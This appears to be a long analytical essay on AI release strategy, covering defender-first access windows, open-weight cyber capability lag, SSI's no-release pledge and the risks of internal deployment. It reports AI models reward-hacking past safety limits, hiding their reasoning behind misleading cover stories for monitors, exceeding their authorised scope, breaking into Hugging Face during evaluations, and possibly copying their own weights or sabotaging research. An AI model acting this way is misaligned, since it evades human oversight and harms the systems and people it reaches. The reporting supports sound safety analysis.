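|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards, immediately | −1.112 | 43.6% |
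| Controlled access, with no planned release | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with almost no safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

These percentages are shares of the input combinations Commey tested, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range he chose for each input. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of combinations when he narrows the ranges and 32.3% when he widens them. It wins in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38.2% in the highest. The best window in the main example lasts 1.72 years, but he capped the length at two years and warns against treating the 1.72 figure as a recommendation.

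None of the paper's inputs comes from data. The author lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated actors take to find a substitute and how many attackers only public release would enable. The paper is a preprint, and its sole author acknowledges using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude to develop the text and code. The use of AI matters little for the formulas, which are short enough to check by hand, but more for the rankings, which the code produces. I would be cautious about citing the 43.6% in favour of open weights or the 32.3% in favour of keeping them closed.

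*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to compare five AI models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, and its results favour giving defenders a head start. If the developer releases each new model to attackers and defenders together, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 as the models improve, while defenders end up about as well off as before. Defenders gain when they get the new model first and attackers stay one generation behind. This result assumes that attackers do stay behind, which is uncertain. Commey's calculation accounts for this by letting attackers find substitutes independently.

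### The chance that a defender-first window works

A defender-first window protects people only if the chosen defenders finish using the model to secure their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and the window has length τ.

The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval dt around time t is μ × exp(−μt) × dt. The chance that adversaries have found nothing by then is exp(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from the start of the window to τ gives Commey's formula:

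**chance of success = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ+λ)τ))**

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat adversaries in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before public release.

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example because 63 days (0.173 years) passed between its announcement and the public release of Fable 5. If defenders need three months on average, μ is 4 a year. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for this case.

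| Adversaries' rate λ | Defenders finish first | Adversaries find a substitute first | Neither happens before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (they never find one) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.95 a year | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| 3 a year | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Defenders differ, so 46% is better read as the average share of them who are ready in time than as the odds of one all-or-nothing contest. The assumed three months is also generous, because it corresponds to the fastest rate in Commey's reference range. His main example uses a rate of 2.5 a year, or nearly five months on average. With that rate and λ at 0.95, the 46% drops to 33%.

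Over a window this short, the defenders' speed matters more than the adversaries'. Even if adversaries could never find a substitute, half the defenders would still be unprepared on day 63. Doubling the window to 126 days would raise the defenders' chance from 46% to 66%, and doubling their speed would raise it to 70%. Lengthening the window also eventually stops helping. At λ = 3, no window gives defenders more than a 57% chance, because adversaries find a substitute first the rest of the time.

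The formula assumes that adversaries get full access to a model when it is publicly released, which is not quite true of Fable 5. Anthropic kept Fable 5 on its own servers and filtered dangerous requests. To the extent that the filters worked, the window for the most dangerous abilities lasted beyond 9 June, and the chance of success was higher than the table shows.

Software security has a much older version of this problem. People who discover a flaw often tell the software's maker privately and wait before publishing it. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu worked out what length of wait is best for society as a whole. Commey points out that the two problems have the same structure. The maker's patch corresponds to the defenders' preparations, and the risk that someone else discovers the flaw corresponds to the risk of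 a substitute.

Releasing an AI model to defenders first differs from reporting a software flaw to its maker in two ways, and both make the AI case harder. A software maker who receives a report knows which flaw to fix, but defenders who receive a new AI model still have to find the flaws. A publication deadline also gives the software maker a reason to hurry. Commey's formula assumes that defenders work at the same speed whatever the deadline, so it can't show whether a shorter window would make them faster.

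### How quickly substitutes appear

The best evidence on substitutes concerns open-weight models, which adversaries can run without anyone watching. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. If adversaries simply waited for an open-weight model, and waited four months on average, λ would be 3 a year, the higher rate in the table above.

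General indexes may understate the gap between open-weight models and the frontier. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and argues that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also depends on which open-weight model is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December and Amazon Ergo 177 days.

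*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cybersecurity gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months in July 2026. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and some that usually need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

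AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The gap had been six to ten months in its internal tests of models from most of 2025.

It isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research estimated the gap at 5.7 months. In October, Barry found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two groups used different tests, which may explain why the later figure is higher.

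Six or seven months before October is March or April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Open-weight models may therefore have been close to its level by the autumn, but the average lag isn't enough to establish that. AISI had warned in July that its own figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

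People can get similar capabilities sooner through a rival's product, such as GPT-5.5. OpenAI released it on 23 April, according to Epoch AI's data, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Mythos Preview was the first, in April. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

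Customers could buy access to an OpenAI model of roughly similar ability while Mythos Preview was still restricted. OpenAI could refuse requests, monitor accounts and close them, so its model did not fully replace Mythos Preview for an attacker. An attacker who could get around those controls had to wait about two weeks, while one who couldn't had to wait months for open weights. A single average rate for "sophisticated adversaries" does not show this difference.

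The lag figures also conflict with the assumption of a constant rate. If open-weight developers reliably need at least four months to catch up, they have almost no chance of producing a substitute in the first 63 days. The top row of the table then applies to an adversary with no other route, and the window is slightly more effective than Commey's formula implies. A constant rate fits theft better, since theft could happen on any day.

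He also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but an open-weight release reaches both on the same day. They may still differ in how soon they can use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run its Kimi K3 model, which a state agency may have ready but a hospital almost certainly won't.

Access is also rarely all or nothing, though the formula requires it to be. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 later did better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was still far behind the leading US models at turning known flaws into working attacks in a joint British and American test. Kimi K3 also helped with such work without refusing. An attacker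 could use it in place of a withheld model for some jobs but not others.

Within a few months, a new model can also succeed at a task that an earlier one failed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, generally released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, succeeded in every completed run. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

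That test is better evidence of the value of what OpenAI was withholding than of danger to any real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. But an attacker using a substitute two months behind would have lacked an important capability.

Cost affects less sophisticated groups more. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

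### How quickly defenders repair what they find

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with partners through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of an update Anthropic published on 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

There seems to be no public total of how many of these flaws the partners had fixed by 9 June, when Fable 5 came out, but the figures for individual companies are encouraging. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, about ten times as many as it had fixed two versions earlier with the help of an older Claude model. Anthropic also reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and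 fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the programme worked, but companies publish their patches, so outsiders can check at least some of these claims.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers had received details of 1,596 vulnerabilities and fixed only 97, about 6%. If they had received every report on the first day and had two months to work on them, their rate μ would be about 0.4 a year, and the chance of success in a 63-day window, with λ at 0.95, would be about 6% instead of 46%. This estimate is too pessimistic, because many of the reports must have arrived later. It still suggests that three months, a reasonable guess for large companies, is too short for many of the projects whose code those companies use.

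Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and says many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches. The company also changed its rules so that partners could share what they found with organisations outside the programme, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. That should help more defenders benefit from the same head start, although each still has to test and install the fix.

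Publishing a patch can even help attackers for a while. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could work out attacks from published fixes before users had received the update. Defenders are therefore not finished until users install the patch, which may be long after the software's maker has written it.

People disagree about whether defenders or attackers adapt faster. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated and argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

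Delangue's company, Hugging Face, recently defended itself with an open model. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the company finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The case shows that restrictions can leave a defender unable to use a leading developer's models when it needs them, even if it pays for an account. It is only one case, though, and it doesn't show that publishing the weights of a more dangerous model would have prevented the attack.

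Papadatos's point about hospitals fits the slow repair of open-source software and supports giving defenders more time. But extra time does little for organisations that aren't using it. Commey suggests tying the end of a window to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise install the patches. A developer following that advice would have to publish how many flaws its model had found, how many flaws defenders had fixed and how many users had installed the fixes.

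## Is it better to release in stages or to release nothing until the end?

Most AI developers sell each new model while they build the next one. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has sold nothing since Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it with two colleagues in June 2024. It plans for its first product to be a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. OpenAI defends the opposite approach, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases increasingly strong models and tries to learn from each one. The two companies disagree less than they did in 2024, because Sutskever has since accepted much of the argument for showing people AI early.

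### The case for releasing nothing

Safe Superintelligence Inc. says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", with no "product cycles" to distract it. This implies, but doesn't quite promise, that it will release nothing earlier. Sutskever went further at the launch, telling Bloomberg that the company "will not do anything else up until then", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders also described their investors and business model as aligned with the goal.

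Neither statement defines superintelligence or names anyone outside the company who would judge whether it was safe. Sutskever did say he meant safety in the sense of nuclear safety, not online content moderation. GZERO Media questions whether a system that deceived its users or made up answers should count as safe.

The main argument for the pledge is that selling products forces a company to compromise. If safety researchers at a company with customers ask for another month of tests, the delay would lose sales and might let a rival launch first, so managers have a reason to refuse. SSI has no launch to postpone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a sense of this pressure on 30 November 2026, when he announced that his company would delay pretraining, the first main phase of training, for a new model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him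 calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Products also take people and computing power away from research. Sutskever made this argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. SSI had by then raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals. But the rivals spend a lot of their computing budget on inference (running finished models for customers), and they need engineers, salespeople and researchers to work on product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that the bigger companies split their research among many more projects. That is a fair point about focus, but it doesn't show that SSI could spend as much on its best idea as OpenAI could on one of its own.

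A company that releases nothing also gives its rivals less to copy. Sutskever told Patel that when a developer launches something built in a new way, its rivals don't learn how it works, but they see that "something different is possible" and start trying to figure it out. He said this as a prediction, not to explain why SSI releases nothing, but it is a good reason to release nothing. Students could reproduce GPT-2 because OpenAI had described its method, whereas SSI hasn't described any of its methods.

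However, SSI is still racing to build AI, though not to sell it. On its website, SSI promises to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. The pledge may protect SSI's researchers from commercial pressure, but it doesn't give anyone else more time to prepare for what SSI builds.

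### The case for stages

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that outperforms humans at a wide range of tasks, would be better than a sudden one. It reasoned that a gradual transition would let people and governments experience the technology, adapt to it and write rules for it while less was at stake. OpenAI has also argued that no developer can foresee every use and abuse of a model, so developers have to learn from how people actually use and abuse it. If a release goes badly, the developer can withdraw the new model and return customers to the previous one, which is only somewhat weaker.

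Patel put an engineering version of this argument to Sutskever. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find. Patel thinks this is mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. He couldn't think of a field where the product had become safe mainly because its designers thought hard about safety.

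The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Aircraft makers test new designs for a long time before carrying passengers, and after a crash there are still plenty of people to investigate it. Learning from failure works when the failures are small enough to recover from, and the people at SSI are worried about a system whose failures might be too large for that.

Release can reveal faults that testing misses. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. It explained afterwards that the results of its usual tests had looked good and that a small group of users had liked the new version in a trial. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

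The public did find the fault, and the step was reversible, which fits OpenAI's argument. But a small trial with real users had not revealed the fault, presumably because people enjoy flattery at first. Careful stages would not have helped much if OpenAI had measured only user satisfaction at each stage. OpenAI could also have acted on the expert testers' unease before releasing anything.

Before GPT-6.1 Astra went on sale, by contrast, OpenAI caught the model's tendency to exceed what users had authorised. Discovering this through customers would have been much worse. People can ignore a flattering chatbot's bad advice, but an agent that exceeds its instructions may delete files or enter someone else's systems before anyone notices.

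The two cases suggest that public release is a good way to find faults that are common, visible and easy to undo, but a bad way to find rare or hidden faults that do lasting damage. A developer that releases in stages still needs to look for that second kind before release, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise.

### How SSI's position has moved

In September 2024, three months after he founded SSI, Sutskever did not rule out releasing an AI as smart as humans before the company had a superintelligence. When an interviewer asked about this, he said the world would have changed so much by then that it was difficult to offer a definitive plan, according to The Star's *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024). In the same interview, he repeated that the first product would be the safe superintelligence.

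When Patel asked in November 2025 whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe". He still saw merit in staying out of the market, but gave two reasons why the plan might change. The first was that superintelligence might take a long time. He guessed that an AI that could learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was five to 20 years away. If it took 20, SSI would release nothing until 2045 under that plan.

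His second reason was that powerful AI does more good if people can see it. People may find an essay about future AI interesting, he said, but watching an AI do something is incomparable. He compared this to how young people can talk about being old and frail without really imagining it. He thinks most people who work on AI can't imagine its future power either. Once they see it, he predicted, AI companies will become much more paranoid about safety, and governments and the public will want to do something.

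Sutskever said that his thinking had changed over the past year and that he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He said this change "may back-propagate into the plans of our company", but he did not announce a new policy.

He also said that he would expect a gradual release even if SSI went straight to superintelligence, and that the only question was what to release first. He imagines the first product as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to learn. After release, it would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error. The original pledge is therefore less extreme than it sounds, because SSI would skip the weaker products that other companies sell along the way but would still introduce its own in steps.

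SSI has not changed its official wording to match his. SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), published on 27 July, still describes SSI as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product, and gives no release date. In it, Sutskever says SSI has research "worthy of scaling up", which sounds more like the start of a large project than the end.

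But a few days later the investor Gavin Baker, who founded Atreides Management, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model in August, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Late that month Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just received access to the year's most important new model. He didn't name it, but people guessed that it was SSI's. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and repeated claims that people close to him were already testing one in secret. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and Sutskever did not comment.

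SSI did not launch anything in August. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, SSI had released no model, product or paper by 14 November, and its updates page had no new posts since the NVIDIA announcement. News outlets had reported no release by 4 December. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would show anything in 2026 from 38% to 8% after Baker's date passed. The Patel interview took place more than eight months before Baker spoke, but the forecast misdates it to July 2026, which makes Sutskever's change of mind look like preparation for an August launch.

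SSI has therefore kept its pledge for about two and a half years, though its chief executive no longer treats it as fixed. Many of the new research companies founded by well-known AI scientists also sell nothing. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 such companies, of which fewer than 35% had a commercial product. But slightly more than half had published code, so SSI shares unusually little even for this group.

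### Whether lessons from weaker models carry over

The argument for releasing in stages depends on whether a developer can learn something from today's model that will still be true of a much stronger one. OpenAI took the optimistic view in 2025, that it can. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it made sense to treat GPT-2 with unusual caution as practice for that moment. It now expects a long series of systems, each more useful than the last, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

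The events of 2026 give this view some support. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mostly failed OpenAI's imitation of the Hugging Face break-in, and GPT-6 Astra later passed it. A lesson from weaker models apparently improved a stronger one. But the original break-in happened during OpenAI's own evaluations, not customer use, so SSI could in principle learn in the same way without releasing anything.

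Other evidence is less encouraging. GPT-6 Astra did well at staying within its authorised scope, but GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks later, fell short. If a lesson can fail to carry over between versions that close together, developers can't rely on it lasting until superintelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra also seemed more likely to notice when it was being tested, so the weaker models that developers learn from may be easier to assess than stronger ones.

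Sutskever told Patel that current methods will go some distance and then "peter out", and that nobody yet knows how to build the kind of system that matters most. If he is right, developers may learn little from the faults of today's chatbots about a system that works differently. That would weaken OpenAI's case for releasing in stages, but it would give little support to SSI's case for waiting until the end. A company with a new method and no users would not have seen how its own system behaved in public, and other companies' experience might not apply.

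Sutskever compares the system SSI wants to build to a 15-year-old, because it would go on learning after people start to use it. That would make the safety work harder to finish before release. The developer could test the system as it was at release, but not how it would behave once it had learned to work as a doctor or programmer, so some of the important evidence would exist only after deployment. This is probably the strongest argument for gradual release, and it follows from SSI's own idea of what it is building.

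Each step may also be too large to reverse. On the AI Security Institute's hardened network, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, with no intermediate model to learn from. Developers can release models at short intervals, or to a few more users at a time, and still get large jumps in ability.

OpenAI's leaders now seem to accept that staged release needs an upper limit. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published an essay calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. The Business Times quotes their worry that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly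 beyond human understanding. Sutskever had told Patel a year earlier that it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how. Iterative deployment on its own sets no such cap, so a developer needs some other way to decide which step should be the last.

### Whether one late release causes a larger shock

If people adapt more easily to several small changes than to one big one, a company that releases nothing until the end will cause more disruption than one that releases in stages. This depends on how disruption grows with the size of the change. Suppose, for illustration, that it grows with the square of the jump in ability. Ten jumps of one unit each would then cause 10 × 1² = 10 units of disruption, and a single jump of ten units would cause 10² = 100. If disruption grew only in proportion to the jump, both approaches would cause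 10 units, and releasing in stages would have no advantage in this respect.

The first assumption seems more realistic. A school can rewrite its exams to allow for an AI that writes essays. It would have more trouble if an AI that could do every part of a teacher's job arrived in the same week. But the calculation also assumes that people finish adapting to one step before the next one comes. OpenAI put GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on sale within about four months in 2026. A court or school system that needs a year to change its rules would have to adapt to all three at once.

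SSI's launch might also be less of a shock than the company's long silence suggests, because people only have to adapt to the difference between the new system and the best one they already use. If rivals have reached eight units when SSI releases a system at ten, the jump is two. SSI would be benefiting from its rivals' gradual releases. The same plan would be far more disruptive if every developer followed it, or if SSI's method turned out to be much better than everyone else's, as the company hopes.

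A gradual release can also speed up on its own. Patel described a model whose many copies each learn a different job and then combine what they have learned. Wide use alone might make such a model superintelligent in effect, even if it never improved its own software. Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, though he noted that the world is large and parts of it move slowly. He expected a strong push to deploy unless regulation prevented it. If Patel is right, a first stage that looks modest at launch could be a large step a year later, and the developer would need to limit both what the copies share and how many customers have one.

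Legislators find it hard to write rules for a technology they haven't seen, and a company that shows them nothing until the end leaves them no time to write any. Sutskever himself predicts that governments will act once AI's power is visible, which is an argument for showing them models early. A private demonstration could partly serve this purpose without putting the model on sale, although the public would have to trust the officials who watched it.

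### Who gets the model first

Releasing a model to one group of users at a time raises a fairness problem, because somebody has to choose the first group. A bank or software company that gets a better model before its competitors has an advantage over them, and those left out will suspect favouritism. They may be right, even if the developer says the first group was chosen for safety reasons.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to business users in Daybreak, its programme for approved testers. On the same day, after a series of attacks on water systems, OpenAI announced more subsidised access to the programme for utilities, local governments and financial institutions. The subsidies partly answer the objection that early access rewards large customers, though OpenAI still decides who qualifies.

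The US government helped choose which organisations got early access to GPT-5.6. Officials may know better than a developer which organisations run vital services. But they could also use this power to reward political allies or punish critics, and a developer that depends on their approval would find it hard to object.

The right first users also depend on what the stage is for. Security teams are a natural choice for repairing software before attackers strike, but a developer that wants to discover faults in its model needs users who resemble its future customers. A preview limited to cybersecurity firms can help defenders and still teach the developer little about how the public will use the model, such as how a lonely teenager will use a chatbot.

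Releasing nothing doesn't entirely avoid the problem of selective early access. According to SSI and NVIDIA's announcement, NVIDIA invested after obtaining "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. An investor and supplier has seen work that independent safety researchers have not. That is normal when a company raises money, but it means that SSI has also given early access to insiders it chose for commercial reasons.

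In 2022 four Stanford University scholars, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich, proposed in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* that a neutral review board decide which researchers get access to developers' models. Researchers would apply with a description of their project, and the board would weigh the benefits and risks. One aim was to open models to people the developers did not already know. Shevlane similarly suggested that independent bodies could set the rules of structured access.

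The Stanford proposal was meant for research and would need changes to work for the previews of 2026. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon lasted about two weeks each, and a board that read applications one at a time might have approved hardly anyone before the models went on general sale. The board could instead approve organisations before a model was ready. Its members would need enough technical knowledge to judge the risks, but they could not work for a company that stood to gain, and somebody would have to appoint them.

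A board would be more useful where the restriction has no planned end, as with Mythos 5 and the advanced cybersecurity features of GPT-6 Astra. An organisation that the developer turns down may have to wait indefinitely, so a right of appeal would be worth the extra weeks. Developers could do part of the board's work themselves by publishing their admission criteria and the number of applicants they reject.

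## What risks remain when a model is used only inside the company?

A model that a developer withholds from customers can still do damage when the company uses it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them. It therefore treats internal deployment as a key source of both benefits and risks.

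METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that checking a model just before its release isn't enough. METR contrasts AI models with cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer and a test before sale makes sense. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, so METR thinks it has more in common with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology. Laboratories that handle those need strict security long before they have a product.

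### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Its sources, more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates, said the unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale and were difficult or even impossible to control in some internal tests.

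Mills gives two technical reasons for this. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for passing a test. A more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety limits. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

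Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also describes the debate these problems caused among staff over whether to keep future models internal, sell only narrower products or stop training. Those who wanted to stop training doubted that the problems could be fixed.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic also said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. The remark about internal models is correct, but it is also convenient for a company that earns its money from releases.

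Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small fraction of the staff at two large companies. Some were outside the companies, and Mills doesn't say how many held each view. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The article is therefore good evidence that the debate exists, which neither company disputed in its reply, but weaker evidence of how most staff see it. According to IBTimes UK, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. Public testimony would let others question their claims.

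### How far ahead the internal models are

Most public evidence about unreleased models comes from mathematics, because people can check a proof without access to the model that produced it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. A day later the groups that maintain Lean and its theorem library, Mathlib, certified the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had run it through several independent checking programs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that these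 programs use different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

A computer can also certify a valid proof of the wrong statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the reviewers therefore confirmed that Alpöge's statement matched the definition already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology separately found that all 175,187 parts of the proof passed, and that its main theorems used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

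The logic is thus about as well checked as it can be, but mathematicians have only begun to understand the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi, which should make it easier to study.

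OpenAI's results have a more mixed status. In September it announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code still contains a solution, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the result.

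In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Outsiders had not verified many of the manuscripts, and OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without a Lean version might contain errors. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can buy. So OpenAI doesn't seem to have got these results just by using more computing power on each problem than a customer could.

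These achievements support the sources' claim that the internal models are unusually strong, but they don't show how much stronger those models are than public ones. Measuring that gap would require giving the same 4,000 problems to a public model and comparing the results. In the Riemann case, IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge did not say which version of Claude he had used, and the description of it as an unreleased research version comes from Mills. Alpöge also steered the work towards a promising approach. A model's strength in mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers during training, may not extend to work that is harder to mark.

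The time between a model's first internal use and its public release may be fairly short. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that it has probably been shorter for recent models, though outsiders often don't know how long it is. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced the model and 105 days before the public got Fable 5. A gap of a few months matters more when models are improving quickly.

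### Accidents during training and testing

METR warns that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) may pursue goals its developer never intended. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. This could happen during training, before the developer runs its pre-release tests. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

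An internal agent can also reach systems that a customer's agent can't. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists training infrastructure, safety tests, model weights and security controls as examples. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that developers often give these models a high degree of autonomy. An internal agent that overstepped its instructions could weaken the tests the next model has to pass, and the developer might not find out until much later.

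METR recommends that developers at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Anthropic took a step in that direction with its 24-hour check of Mythos Preview. But one day is too short to reveal a fault that appears only in long projects, and a check done after training can't prevent an accident during training.

### Theft and misuse by staff

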